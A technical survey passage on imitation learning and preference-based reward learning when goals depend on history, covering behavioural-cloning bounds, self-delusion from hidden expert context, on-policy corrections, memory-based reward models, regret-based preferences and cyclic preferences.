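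They show that remembering the total reward so far is enough to reproduce the expert's distribution of returns exactly. Rounding the totals keeps the memory small, and the number of demonstrations needed then grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In 50 small random environments with history-dependent experts, ordinary behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's action frequencies in each state, still had an error of 0.068 after 10,000 demonstrations. Cloning with a memory of the total reached 0.005. The error is the average distance returns would have to shift to turn the learner's distribution into the expert's, and returns ranged from 0 to 5. When the experts were memoryless, ordinary cloning was slightly better, at 0.003 against 0.004.

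A reward learner can't remember past rewards because it doesn't know the reward function. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a polynomial number of demonstrations is still enough to estimate the expert's return distribution under every Markov reward at once. If the dynamics are known, a policy that fits all these estimates will have a return distribution close to the expert's under every Markov reward, but they have no practical algorithm for finding such a policy.

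This is compatible with the billion demonstrations because the two results measure error differently. Two policies with exactly the same return distribution under every Markov reward must also have the same distribution over trajectories. But a reward that gives a billion sequences different returns must give many of them almost equal returns, so confusing those sequences counts as a tiny error. A learner can therefore be close to the expert under every Markov reward and still fail at a goal that depends on the exact sequence, such as entering the right code after a long series of prompts.

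## Can a learner imitate an expert by using its whole history?

Matching whole histories can take a billion demonstrations if the expert might use the past in any way. If the learner chooses from a smaller set of policies, a few thousand can be enough, even for goals that depend on the past. But the learner has to see the information the expert acts on. Otherwise, a learner with a memory may treat its own past guesses as evidence of what the expert knew and keep repeating them.

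### A guarantee for whole trajectories

Behavioural cloning usually means minimising the log loss, which charges a policy $\log\frac{1}{\pi(a\mid h)}$ for each action $a$ that the expert took after history $h$. The lower the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action, the higher the charge. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the policy $\hat\pi$ with the lowest total charge satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

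$$D_H^2(\Pr\nolimits_{\hat\pi},\Pr\nolimits_E)\;\le\;\frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of demonstrations, $\Pi$ is the set of policies the learner chooses from, and $|\Pi|$ is the size of that set. $\Pr_{\hat\pi}$ and $\Pr_E$ are the learner's and the expert's distributions over complete trajectories. The squared Hellinger distance between two distributions,

$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_\tau\Big(\sqrt{P(\tau)}-\sqrt{Q(\tau)}\Big)^2,$$

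runs from 0 if they are identical to 2 if they never overlap. In the test-then-submit task, a policy that tosses a coin at every step produces the expert's trajectory a quarter of the time, which puts it at a squared distance of 1.

A loss on single actions can control whole trajectories because a trajectory's probability is the product of the policy's action probabilities and the environment's response probabilities. The response probabilities are the same for every policy, so minimising the log loss selects the policy that makes the recorded trajectories most likely.

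Foster and colleagues define policies on the states of an MDP, so their theorem formally assumes Markov states. However, those states can be as complicated as we like. For language models, they define the state as the prompt plus every token (a word or part of one) so far. A full history can serve as the state in the same way, as long as the expert also acts on that history alone.

Like closeness in total variation, closeness in Hellinger distance covers goals that depend on the past. For any score $F$ between 0 and 1 of a complete trajectory, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give the inequality

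$$\mathbb E_{\hat\pi}[F]\;\ge\;\mathbb E_E[F]-D_H(\Pr\nolimits_{\hat\pi},\Pr\nolimits_E).$$

This follows from the total variation bound on scores, because total variation distance never exceeds Hellinger distance.

With a million candidate policies and 10,000 demonstrations, the learner's average score is within 0.06 of the expert's, with 95% confidence. If the expert never randomises, a sharper bound limits the loss to about 0.014. This is because the learner can score lower only if it departs from the expert's choices at least once, and Foster and colleagues show that the chance of this is at most four times the squared distance.

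This is consistent with the example of the billion demonstrations, where the expert's last action could be either of two options after each of a billion sequences. $\Pi$ therefore had to contain $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ policies. The logarithm of that number is about 690 million, so the bound is useless until $n$ is well over a billion.

The length of the episode doesn't appear in the bound, although a longer task may need a larger $\Pi$. Foster and colleagues trained a small language model to close brackets in the right order, a goal that depends on the entire string. With a fixed number of demonstrations, the imitator fell further behind the expert as strings got longer, and a rough measure of the expert network's complexity also rose. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, where longer episodes didn't require a more complex expert, the gap didn't grow as episodes lengthened from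 50 to 500 steps.

### What if the expert knows more?

The theorem also assumes that $\Pi$ contains the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues study the case where it doesn't, for example because the expert uses the full history and the learner's policies use only the current state. Even if some policy in $\Pi$ has a squared distance of only $\varepsilon^2$ from the expert, minimizing log loss can select one whose squared distance grows in proportion to $\varepsilon^2H$ over $H$ steps, until it reaches a constant. Any method that adds up a separate loss for each step can produce this growth. Another estimator avoids it but is computationally impractical.

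Giving the learner a longer memory helps if the expert relies on the recorded past. It may not help if the expert has privileged information, meaning something the learner can't observe. Let $c$ be a hidden context that stays fixed for an episode, such as which server has failed. The expert's trajectories then have probability

$$\Pr\nolimits_E(\tau)=p(o_0)\sum_c p(c\mid o_0)\prod_t \pi_E(a_t\mid c,h_t)\,P(o_{t+1}\mid c,h_t,a_t).$$

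If the context affects only the expert's actions, the last factor doesn't depend on $c$ and comes out of the sum. A policy that copies the expert's average behaviour after each history then reproduces the expert's trajectories exactly. Suppose users privately tell an expert whether to indent with tabs or spaces, and half want each. The learner picks a style at random in the first file and repeats it in the second. Repeating its own first choice is correct here, because the expert's files always match too. Half the users still get the wrong style, because the right one depends on a preference that the history doesn't include. The learner can never detect these errors, since nothing it observes depends on that preference.

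If the context also affects later observations, the last factor stays inside the sum. Unlike a learner's guesses, the expert's actions are then evidence of how the environment will respond. A learner can match the expert's action frequencies after every history in the data and still get very different trajectories when it acts. But it may also be able to work out the context from the observations.

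### Five arms and a learner that won't let go

*Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) tests this with a five-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly pulls one of five levers, or "arms". One arm, chosen at random, is correct throughout an episode. The expert knows which one it is but sometimes pulls one of the others at random by mistake. After each pull, the learner sees a positive or negative signal, which is sometimes wrong. It never sees the reward, which is 1 for the correct arm and 0 for the rest.

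Suppose the expert errs 10% of the time and the signal is wrong 40% of the time. The learner starts with no information, pulls arm 1 at random and gets a negative signal. If it treats the pull as the expert's, it reasons that an expert would pull arm 1 with probability 0.9 if that arm were correct, and 0.025 otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability that arm 1 is correct is

$$\frac{0.2\times0.9\times0.4}{0.2\times0.9\times0.4+0.8\times0.025\times0.6}\approx0.86.$$

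If it treats the pull as its own, only the signal counts as evidence:

$$\frac{0.2\times0.4}{0.2\times0.4+0.8\times0.6}\approx0.14.$$

Each learner then acts as the expert would, given its belief. The first pulls arm 1 again with probability 0.78, and the second with probability 0.15.

The first calculation would be correct if the expert had made the pull. The expert makes every pull in the demonstrations, so a learner that predicts the demonstrations perfectly has learned this calculation, and more demonstrations would only reinforce it. The calculation becomes wrong when the learner starts acting, because the learner then makes the pulls instead of the expert.

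Swamy and colleagues ran both kinds of learner for 2,000 steps, with 100 trials at each setting. The learner that discounted its own pulls matched the expert at every setting except where the signal was wrong exactly half the time and therefore carried no information. The other learner matched the expert at some settings, but at others it chose an arm at random and kept pulling it, which they call latching. There it was right only a fifth of the time, even after 2,000 signals. A slight change in either error rate could switch this learner from success to failure, which they call a phase transition.

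A short calculation shows where the switch happens. Suppose the learner has settled on a wrong arm. With an expert error of 10%, each further pull multiplies the odds of that arm against the correct one by $0.9/0.025=36$. If the signal is wrong 40% of the time, a negative signal divides those odds by only 1.5, so even an unbroken run of negative signals makes the learner more certain. The signal wins only if it is wrong less than once in 37 times, because a negative signal then divides the odds by more than 36. (Allowing for misleading signals and occasional pulls of the correct arm gives the same threshold.)

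If the expert errs 40% of the time, each pull multiplies the odds by only 6, and the threshold rises to one in seven. So the learner does better with a less reliable expert, as Swamy and colleagues found.

The bandit is adapted from *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021), which calls the mistake self-delusion. In the paper's simplest example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog, and the expert knows which is which. A learner that imitates the expert picks a box at random and immediately becomes certain that the box holds the prize. In the paper's version of the bandit, the expert errs 40% of the time and the signal is wrong 25% of the time, which is above the one-in-seven threshold. The paper shows three runs of 20 steps for each learner. The learner that took its own actions as evidence settled on a wrong arm in two runs, while the one that didn't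 found the right arm in all three.

Their remedy is to treat the learner's actions as interventions. In causal inference, an intervention sets a variable from outside, so its value is not evidence about the variable's usual causes. The learner therefore updates its beliefs on what it observes after acting, but never on its own choice of action. To choose an action, it can draw a context at random from its current beliefs and do what the expert would do in that context, a method known as Thompson sampling.

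In a bandit with known probabilities, it is easy to delete the term for the learner's own past choices. A network trained to predict the next action has no separate term to delete, so the correction has to be made through training.

### Training on the learner's own histories

Off-policy imitation uses only recordings of the expert. On-policy imitation lets the learner act during training and corrects it on the histories its own actions produce. In DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, the learner acts, the expert says what it would have done at each step, and the learner trains on those answers. Ortega and colleagues propose a nearly identical procedure called counterfactual teaching. The expert knows the context, so the learner finds out what to do after a wrong guess instead of assuming that the guess was right.

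DAgger was designed for a different problem, covariate shift, in which a slightly imperfect learner drifts into situations that the expert never visited, where it has no examples to follow. Covariate shift becomes less serious as the learner's predictions improve. Foster and colleagues prove that when $\Pi$ contains the expert and the learner uses log loss, asking the expert during training can't improve on recordings in general, although it helps for some sets of policies. Ortega and colleagues point out that the bias from a hidden context, unlike covariate shift, remains however much data the learner has and however flexible it is.

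Recordings alone can't supply the missing answers. Once the learner acts differently from the recorded expert, the rest of that recording no longer applies. Another recording may begin with the learner's action, but the expert may have chosen it because the context was different. Ortega and colleagues conclude that learning from recordings requires assumptions about what the expert knew, but leave open how to build those assumptions into training.

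Swamy and colleagues prove that on-policy methods can match the expert's average reward per step over a long enough episode. Their result requires that:

- the history eventually reveals what matters about the context,
- the learner can represent a policy whose errors shrink to zero over time, and
- for methods that query the expert, the cost of recovering from any mistake is bounded.

If the long-run error is $\varepsilon$ instead of zero, the average shortfall is at most $\varepsilon$ times the recovery cost. Adversarial imitation, which never queries the expert, can also work if it compares whole histories. For off-policy methods, the bound adds up the errors over the whole episode, including early ones, and Swamy and colleagues show that the shortfall is this large on some problems.

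An average over a long episode gives little weight to early mistakes. That suits a bandit, but it makes the average a poor guide to performance on a task where the first wrong guess ends the episode or deletes the files. Even when mistakes do little harm, an on-policy imitator may not look for the information it needs. In the failed-server example, the expert would never advise pressing the diagnostic button. Foster and colleagues construct a similar case, in which one state would reveal which expert the learner is imitating. DAgger never visits that state because the expert doesn't, while an algorithm that explores deliberately learns the expert's policy after a few episodes.

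Swamy and colleagues also tested simulated running robots. In one task, a robot called HalfCheetah had to run at a target speed that only the expert saw, while the learner saw whether it was running too fast or too slow. In the other, a four-legged robot called Ant learned its target speed only at step 200. Giving behavioural cloning the last five steps instead of only the current one lowered its return in both tasks. DAgger's return didn't drop sharply with the extra history, and its predictions of the expert's actions eventually improved. These results are averages over only four runs, and five steps is a short memory, so they show that history can hurt cloning more convincingly than they show that on-policy learners can use a long past. For years, developers of self-driving cars had reported similar behaviour in cloned drivers, which simply repeated their last steering or braking action.

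### Language models that continue their own mistakes

A language model learns from text whose writers knew things that the text doesn't state, and then reads its own output as part of the context. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the correction that the menu has tacos instead, and says cheeseburgers again when asked a second time. They expect the problem to be small if the conversation reveals most of what the writer knew. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) describes another way for prediction to mislead an agent. If most people who start a difficult manoeuvre fail, a good predictor treats starting it as a sign of failure, even if an expert would start it and succeed.

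In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested on-policy training on agents that fix software bugs. The student was a 32-billion-parameter model already trained on demonstrations from a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In their method, the student starts a task and the expert takes over at a random turn. The student then trains only on the expert's turns, and only from runs that pass the tests. In one run, the student spent 29 turns failing to locate a bug before the expert found and fixed it.

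The student initially solved 31.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Training on 3,000 more full demonstrations raised this to 36.0%, while 961 corrected runs plus 961 full demonstrations raised it to 39.0%. The best mixture reached 40.0%. When the student also trained on its own part of the corrected runs, the result fell to 31.8%, and almost all the benefit disappeared. (A smaller student showed no such difference.)

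This is good evidence for on-policy training, but it doesn't test hidden contexts, because the student and the expert read the same transcript. Lauffer and colleagues attribute the problem to covariate shift. In their measurements, the difference between the cloned students' histories and the expert's rose sharply between turns 10 and 30 and then kept growing. The corrections also did little to reduce repetition. Among failed runs that never submitted a solution, a judging model classified 58% as stuck in a loop before the extra training, 50% after more full demonstrations, and 52% to 54% when the training included corrections.

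*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether models continue their own mistakes. The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but without intermediate reasoning even the best of the main group made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with a perfect history, and it fell further as that share rose. This effect of past errors, called "self-conditioning", was just as strong in larger models but largely absent in models that reasoned before answering.

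The task gives a model all the information it needs to add correctly. But earlier errors in a text can suggest a careless writer, so a model trained to predict text may continue making errors. On this reading, the writer's competence is the hidden context, and the model wrongly treats its own errors as evidence of it. Sinha and colleagues offer a similar explanation, though their experiment doesn't show whether the errors would do less harm if the model were told that someone else had made them.

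The difficulty of each step also matters. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a model had to keep a written counter and add 1 to it at every step. The counter stayed accurate over lengths at which the running total had failed. The paper attributes this to the simpler update, which required no number lookup or two-digit addition.

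## Do preference comparisons need Markov states?

Imitation learning can fail when the expert acts on information the learner lacks. Preference learning avoids this problem because nobody has to demonstrate the task. People choose the better of two complete trajectories, and in principle a learner can recover any goal, Markov or not, from these choices. In practice, engineers usually reintroduce the Markov assumption through the reward model they fit and through the short clips they show people in place of complete trajectories.

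### What choices between whole trajectories reveal

Suppose people have some score $F(\tau)$ for every complete trajectory, and their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with $F$ in place of the return. The log-odds of each choice are then a difference in scores:

$$\log\frac{\Pr(\tau\succ\tau')}{\Pr(\tau'\succ\tau)}=F(\tau)-F(\tau').$$

Fix one reference trajectory $\tau_0$ and compare every other trajectory with it. Rearranging gives

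$$F(\tau)=F(\tau_0)+\log\frac{\Pr(\tau\succ\tau_0)}{\Pr(\tau_0\succ\tau)}.$$

The choice probabilities therefore determine every score up to a constant, $F(\tau_0)$. This constant shifts every policy's expected score by the same amount, so it doesn't change which policy is best.

This proof doesn't use states, dynamics or per-step rewards. $F$ could be 1 if two files have matching indentation and 0 otherwise, which no Markov reward can express. But the evaluator and the learner both need the full trajectory (evaluators who see only part of the behaviour raise separate problems).

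*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves the corresponding result for Markov rewards. Comparisons of complete trajectories determine the reward except for steps that can never occur and potential shaping in which every starting state has the same potential. Such shaping changes every return by $-\Phi(s_0)$, which is the same constant in another form. The Markov assumption matters only for turning scores of trajectories into rewards for steps.

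The result does depend on how people make mistakes. Perfectly consistent choices reveal only the order of the scores, which isn't enough to decide whether a gamble is worth taking, as with the earlier coin toss between 11 and 0. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with a safe action that earns 0 and a risky one that is equally likely to win some amount or lose 10. The risk is worth taking if the win is 11 but not if it is 9, yet consistent choices rank the three outcomes the same way in both cases. Bradley–Terry choices also reveal the gaps between scores, because people pick the worse trajectory more often when the gap is small.

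Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would choose safety over the win about once in 60,000 comparisons if the win is worth 11, and once in 8,100 if it is worth 9. Unlimited data would distinguish the two cases, but real evaluators make careless mistakes far more often than that. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) assumes that people answer at random 10% of the time. A learner that ignored these lapses would never infer a gap of more than $\log 19\approx2.9$ between any two trajectories.

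Learning a separate score for each trajectory also takes a lot of data. If a trajectory consists of ten yes-or-no decisions, there are 1,024 trajectories and so 1,023 unknown scores relative to the reference. If each decision adds its own amount to the score, there are only ten unknowns. This is a good practical reason to build a score out of steps, but many goals can't be expressed that way.

### What happens when a reward model adds up steps

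Christiano and colleagues use the usual method, in which a neural network scores each observation and action and the total scores predict people's choices. They knew that scoring each step separately was a restriction. In their Atari experiments, the reward could depend on the last four observations, and they suggested using a recurrent network over the whole sequence for partially observable environments. However, most work still assumes a Markov reward, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

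The test-then-submit task shows how a reward model that sees only the screen and the action can fail to fit preferences. Suppose people compare three complete runs, without discounting, that have zero, one and two tests before submission. The runs score 0, 1 and 1, because a second test neither helps nor hurts. The model has one reward $a$ for testing and another $b$ for submitting, so it gives the runs totals of $b$, $a+b$ and $2a+b$. Matching the first two scores requires $a=1$, but matching the last two requires $a=0$, so the model can't match all three.

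If people compare the three pairs equally often, the best fit is a compromise. Let $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$. Setting the derivative of the likelihood to zero gives

$$\sigma(a)+\sigma(2a)=\frac{3\sigma(1)+\tfrac12}{2}\approx1.347,$$

and so $a\approx0.49$. Every test now appears to earn 0.49, and an agent that maximises the total keeps testing forever. More comparisons won't help, because this is already the best fit to the exact choice probabilities.

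Discounting during training doesn't solve the problem either. Every run contains exactly one submission, so $b$ cancels out of every comparison and could have any value. With a discount of 0.9, testing forever is worth about 4.9. The agent earns 0 either way, because it submits at once if $b$ is larger than that and never submits if $b$ is smaller.

The comparisons contained the right answer, but the reward model couldn't represent it. The same can happen in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025), which uses comparisons to correct a reward function that a person wrote. It has people compare whole trajectories to reduce errors from a wrong model of how people judge segments. But it learns a separate correction for each transition $(s,a,s')$, so if the state is only the screen, the correction for testing runs into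 the same contradiction.

Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, also assume that rewards add up over steps. In each episode, someone compares the agent's trajectory with a fixed reference, as in the proof above, and the method estimates the reward from features of the whole trajectory. That estimate could work just as well with features that depend on the past in complicated ways. But the planner needs rewards to add up, because it tracks the reward so far to avoid the worst outcomes.

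### Reward models with memory

Early, Bewley and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning*, keep the sum but let each term depend on a memory $m_t$:

$$F(\tau)=\sum_t R(s_t,a_t,m_{t+1}),\qquad m_{t+1}=\delta(m_t,s_t,a_t).$$

In the testing task, $m$ could be the "tested" bit. They use a recurrent network to learn $R$ and the update rule $\delta$ together. In one of their five tasks, a treasure gives reward only if the agent has already collected a key, but the recorded state is just the agent's position. In another, the treasure gives a reward of −1 per step until step 50 and +1 per step after that, but the state doesn't include the time.

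The researchers gave the learned memory to both the agent and the reward model. The agent needs it because a memoryless agent in the discounted testing task earns at most 0.52, even with perfect rewards. Their agents matched, and sometimes exceeded, agents that had the true hidden state and the true rewards. The experiments used simulated evaluators who gave each trajectory a numerical score, which is more informative than a comparison. The researchers also knew in advance that two numbers were enough to store the memory, and designed the networks accordingly.

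*Preference Transformer* (2023) learns from real people's comparisons. It predicts choices from a weighted sum, $\sum_t w_t\hat r_t$, where each reward $\hat r_t$ can depend on earlier steps and each weight $w_t$ indicates how much that step mattered. It can therefore represent dependencies within a segment, but it can't learn about anything that happened before the segment began.

### Short clips

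The clips in Christiano and colleagues' experiments lasted one to two seconds, so people took only three to five seconds to answer an average query. The researchers collected about 100 times as many comparisons as earlier studies that used whole trajectories, with less than ten times as much human time.

If the reward is Markov, clips can even be more informative than complete trajectories. Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons between all possible clips determine the reward for every possible transition exactly, with no ambiguity from reward shaping. Comparing a single step with an empty clip, whose return is 0, reveals the reward for that step.

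When the reward depends on earlier events, a clip can leave those events out. Suppose a two-second clip shows the courier robot arriving at a patient's door, several minutes after it either visited the pharmacy or skipped it. An evaluator who sees only the clip can't tell whether the delivery succeeded. A reward model with memory doesn't help, even if it has the whole trajectory, because the evaluator's answers contain no information about the pharmacy visit.

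Clips of equal length cause another problem, even when the reward is Markov. Adding a constant to the reward for every step adds the same amount to both clips, so it doesn't affect any choice between them. But as Knox and colleagues point out, it can reverse the goal if the agent can influence how long an episode lasts. In a maze where each step has a reward of -1, the agent should find the exit quickly. Adding 2 to every reward makes each step worth +1, so the agent should never leave.

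Comparing trajectories of different lengths would reveal the constant. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) reports an experiment in which adding comparisons that help to determine it led to near-optimal behaviour more often on every dataset. Christiano and colleagues instead normalised their learned rewards to average zero. This is harmless when every episode has the same length, but otherwise the arbitrary choice of average can determine whether the agent learns to end the episode or prolong it.

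### Choosing by regret

People may also judge a clip by more than the rewards in it. Knox and colleagues compare two clips of a car. In the first, the car speeds towards a brick wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car escapes a crash by scraping along the wall. The first clip has a higher total reward because it contains no damage, but most people would surely prefer the second.

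Knox and colleagues therefore propose that people choose by regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best ones available. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest expected return from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the highest expected return after first taking action $a$. The regret of a clip $c$ with $k$ steps is

$$\text{regret}(c)=\sum_{t=0}^{k-1}\big[V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

If the dynamics are deterministic and there is no discounting, a clip's regret equals $V^*(s_0)$ minus the sum of the clip's total reward and the value of its last state, $V^*(s_k)$. In the maze, a clip of two steps towards the exit and a clip of two steps directly away from it both have a total reward of −2. The first has a regret of 0, while the second has a regret of 4 because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back.

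Knox and colleagues prove that an unlimited number of choices based on regret is enough to determine which policies are optimal, even if people never make mistakes. A clip has the lowest possible regret, 0, only if every action in it is optimal, so the top-ranked clips show the best actions in every state. This also removes the problem of the added constant, because a constant that changes which actions are best also changes the ranking.

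The proof requires a value for each state, so the past matters only if the state contains it. In the undiscounted testing task, submitting has a regret of 1 if the code is untested and 0 if it is tested, although the clip looks the same. Complete runs don't help a learner that records only the screen. When two complete runs start in the same state and the dynamics are deterministic, the regret model makes the same predictions as the total-reward model, so a test must again be worth both 1 and 0.

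There is some evidence that people choose by regret. Knox and colleagues asked people to compare clips from a delivery game in which an agent crosses a grid to a destination while avoiding sheep. The regret model predicted their choices better, and the rewards it learned led to better policies. But the agent's location was a complete Markov state in that game, so the experiment doesn't show how people judge behaviour when the past matters.

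*SP3O* (2026) objects that the regret model assumes people understand the environment's full dynamics, and proposes a model between the two. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or interface design can influence which they judge.

Assuming the wrong preference model can be harmless. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies what happens when people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by summed reward. The "reward" that best fits their choices is the optimal advantage, $A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$, because its sum over a clip is the negative of the regret. The advantage is 0 for the best actions and negative for all others, so an agent that maximises it still acts optimally.

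However, when clips have equal lengths, adding a constant to the reward at every step doesn't change the preferences that the learner's model predicts. Even if the record includes the "tested" bit, testing again has an advantage of 0 in the undiscounted task, so adding any positive constant makes it best to test forever.

### Evaluators with hidden internal states

A person's reaction to a text may depend on whether earlier paragraphs were confusing or funny. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially-Observed Reward States in RLHF* (Kausik, Mutti and colleagues, 2024) models this by giving the evaluator a hidden internal state $u_t$, such as a mood or a level of confidence that the text is making sense. This state can depend on everything that has happened so far, and the evaluator's satisfaction is $r_t(s_t,u_t,a_t)$. The agent sees the environment's state $s_t$, whose dynamics are Markov,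 but never sees $u_t$ or the satisfaction. It gets noisy feedback at some steps, either as good-or-bad ratings or as comparisons between two trajectories.

An agent that ignores internal states may do badly even with unlimited data. In one of Kausik and colleagues' examples, the environment starts in state 1 and then moves to state 1 or state 2 with equal probability at every step, whatever the agent does. The evaluator is satisfied only if the agent takes action B until state 2 first appears and action A from then on. This is easy for an agent that remembers whether state 2 has appeared. A memoryless agent in state 1 at the third step can't tell whether it has, and the two possibilities are equally likely. The memoryless agent therefore satisfies the evaluator at most 75% of the time, even if it knows which step it is on.

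Using the whole history as the state would solve this but could require an enormous amount of data. Kausik and colleagues show that a learner can do better by using the fact that the environment itself is still Markov. Over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $S$ states, $A$ actions and ratings at $p$ steps per episode, one of their algorithms has a total shortfall from the best policy of at most

$$\tilde O\!\left(\Big(pS\sqrt{HA}+\sum_t\sqrt{d_{E,t}\,d_{C,t}}\Big)\sqrt T\right).$$

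The sum runs over the steps with feedback, and $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Since the total grows with $\sqrt T$, the average shortfall per episode approaches zero. (Learning theorists call this total "regret" as well, but it measures an algorithm's performance, not the quality of a clip.)

The first term accounts for learning the dynamics. With ten states, four actions, 20 steps and one rating per episode, it is about 89. If every history counted as a separate state, there would be about $10^{32}$ states, and this term would grow exponentially with the length of the episode. The second term accounts for learning how the evaluator reacts. It depends on $d_C$, which measures how many evaluators the learner considers possible, and $d_E$, which measures how many histories the learner may have to try before it can predict reactions to the rest. If the evaluator could react to histories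 in any way, this term would still grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

The guarantee also assumes that the observed history fully determines the internal state, by a rule from a known class. An evaluator who is in a bad mood for reasons outside that history violates it. The bound limits the number of episodes but not the computing time. The algorithm has to search for the best history-dependent policy under every model that remains plausible, which may be impractical.

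Feedback along the way can make learning much easier. Kausik and colleagues consider a combination lock that clicks after each correct digit, as long as all earlier digits were correct. A six-digit lock has a million combinations, but someone who can always hear the clicks needs at most 60 tries. If feedback comes only at the end, every algorithm's worst-case shortfall grows at least in proportion to $\sqrt{A^HT}$, where $A^H$ is the number of combinations.

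Their first algorithm does not take advantage of the clicks because it learns the rewards at different steps separately. A second algorithm uses whole histories as states but links the values of successive steps. Its bound depends on the ten options per digit, whereas the bound from the usual analysis depends on the million combinations. Using whole histories as states is therefore wasteful for learning Markov dynamics, but it can work well when frequent feedback lets the learner master one step at a time.

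### Why comparisons aren't just another kind of rating

Kausik and colleagues prove that, unless all policies are equally good, an algorithm designed for ratings always fails if it treats each pair of trajectories as one large trajectory and the difference in their scores as the rating. The algorithm learns to maximise that difference, so it pairs the best policy with the worst.

In the undiscounted testing task, the algorithm would forever show people a run that tests code and submits it, worth 1, next to a run that submits untested code, worth 0. No other pair has a larger difference. The runs would therefore average 0.5, although the algorithm has found a policy that earns 1.

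Kausik and colleagues instead keep a list of policies that might still be optimal given the data so far. In each round, they compare the two policies on the list for which the result is most uncertain. Bad policies drop off the list as evidence accumulates, so later comparisons are between better policies. With comparisons chosen this way, the total shortfall, now averaged over the two policies, has a bound of the same form as for ratings.

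### When no score fits

Everything so far assumes that each trajectory has a score. This assumption is testable because it implies that the log-odds of choosing trajectory A over C equal the log-odds of choosing A over B plus those of choosing B over C.

Groups of people can easily violate this rule. Suppose three users rank three answers as $A \succ B \succ C$, $B \succ C \succ A$, and $C \succ A \succ B$. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. The log-odds around this cycle should sum to 0, but they sum to $3\log2\approx2.1$. If people compare all pairs equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives the three answers equal scores, so it predicts a 50% chance for every choice. A single person can have cyclic preferences too, for example by choosing whichever option is better on two out of three features.

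Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, do without scores altogether. In what they call a Markov decision contest, a number $M\big((s,a),(s',a')\big)$ says how strongly people prefer taking action $a$ in state $s$ to taking $a'$ in $s'$. Swapping the two pairs reverses the sign. Let $x_\pi(s,a)$ be the fraction of time that policy $\pi$ spends on each pair in the long run, which is the undiscounted counterpart of an occupancy measure. A policy $\pi$ is optimal if no other policy $\pi'$ beats it on average. In symbols, if we independently draw one state-action pair $z$ according to the fractions of $\pi$ and another, $z'$, according to those of $\pi'$, then

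$$\mathbb E_{z\sim x_\pi,\;z'\sim x_{\pi'}}\big[M(z,z')\big]\ge0\quad\text{for every }\pi'.$$

An ordinary MDP is the special case in which $M$ is the difference between two rewards.

One theorem shows that some memoryless policy is optimal even among policies that can use their whole histories. The theorem requires the environment to be unichain, which means that under any deterministic memoryless policy, the agent can end up circulating in only one group of states. An environment with two rooms, each impossible to leave once entered, fails this condition. The theorem also considers only policies whose long-run fractions exist.

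The proof uses the same idea as occupancy matching. The objective depends on a policy only through its long-run fractions, and in a unichain environment every history-dependent policy has the same fractions as some memoryless one. Choosing a policy then becomes a two-player zero-sum game in which each player picks a set of fractions. The possible fractions form a closed, convex set, so a standard theorem guarantees an optimal strategy. Since the game is symmetric, this strategy can't lose on average.

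The optimal policy may have to randomise, unlike in an MDP. In one simulated task, a walking robot's high gait beats its fast gait, fast beats stable, and stable beats high. Any single gait loses to one of the others, so the optimal policy spends a third of its time on each.

Finding an optimal policy takes polynomial time, as does solving an MDP. A standard way to solve the game would treat each deterministic memoryless policy as a separate strategy, and with 20 states and four actions there are about a trillion of them. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead describe the possible fractions with linear equations, one for each state, so the linear program for this example has only 101 variables and 181 constraints.

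For larger problems, they give an iterative algorithm whose disadvantage against the strongest rival shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds. They compared a neural-network version with SPPO (Swamy, Dann and others, 2024), which gets one preference signal per episode and spreads it evenly over the steps. The better-performing variant learned more efficiently than SPPO on both tasks with cyclic preferences. On 11 standard control tasks, where the preferences came from ordinary rewards, it did better on seven and worse on one.

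These results drop the assumption that preferences come from a score, but they keep a form of the Markov assumption because people compare single state-action pairs. If the state in the testing task is only the screen, submitting tested code and submitting untested code are the same pair $(s,a)$. Swapping the two pairs in a comparison reverses the sign of $M$, so $M$ must be 0 when the pairs are identical. People therefore can't express a preference between submitting tested code and submitting untested code.

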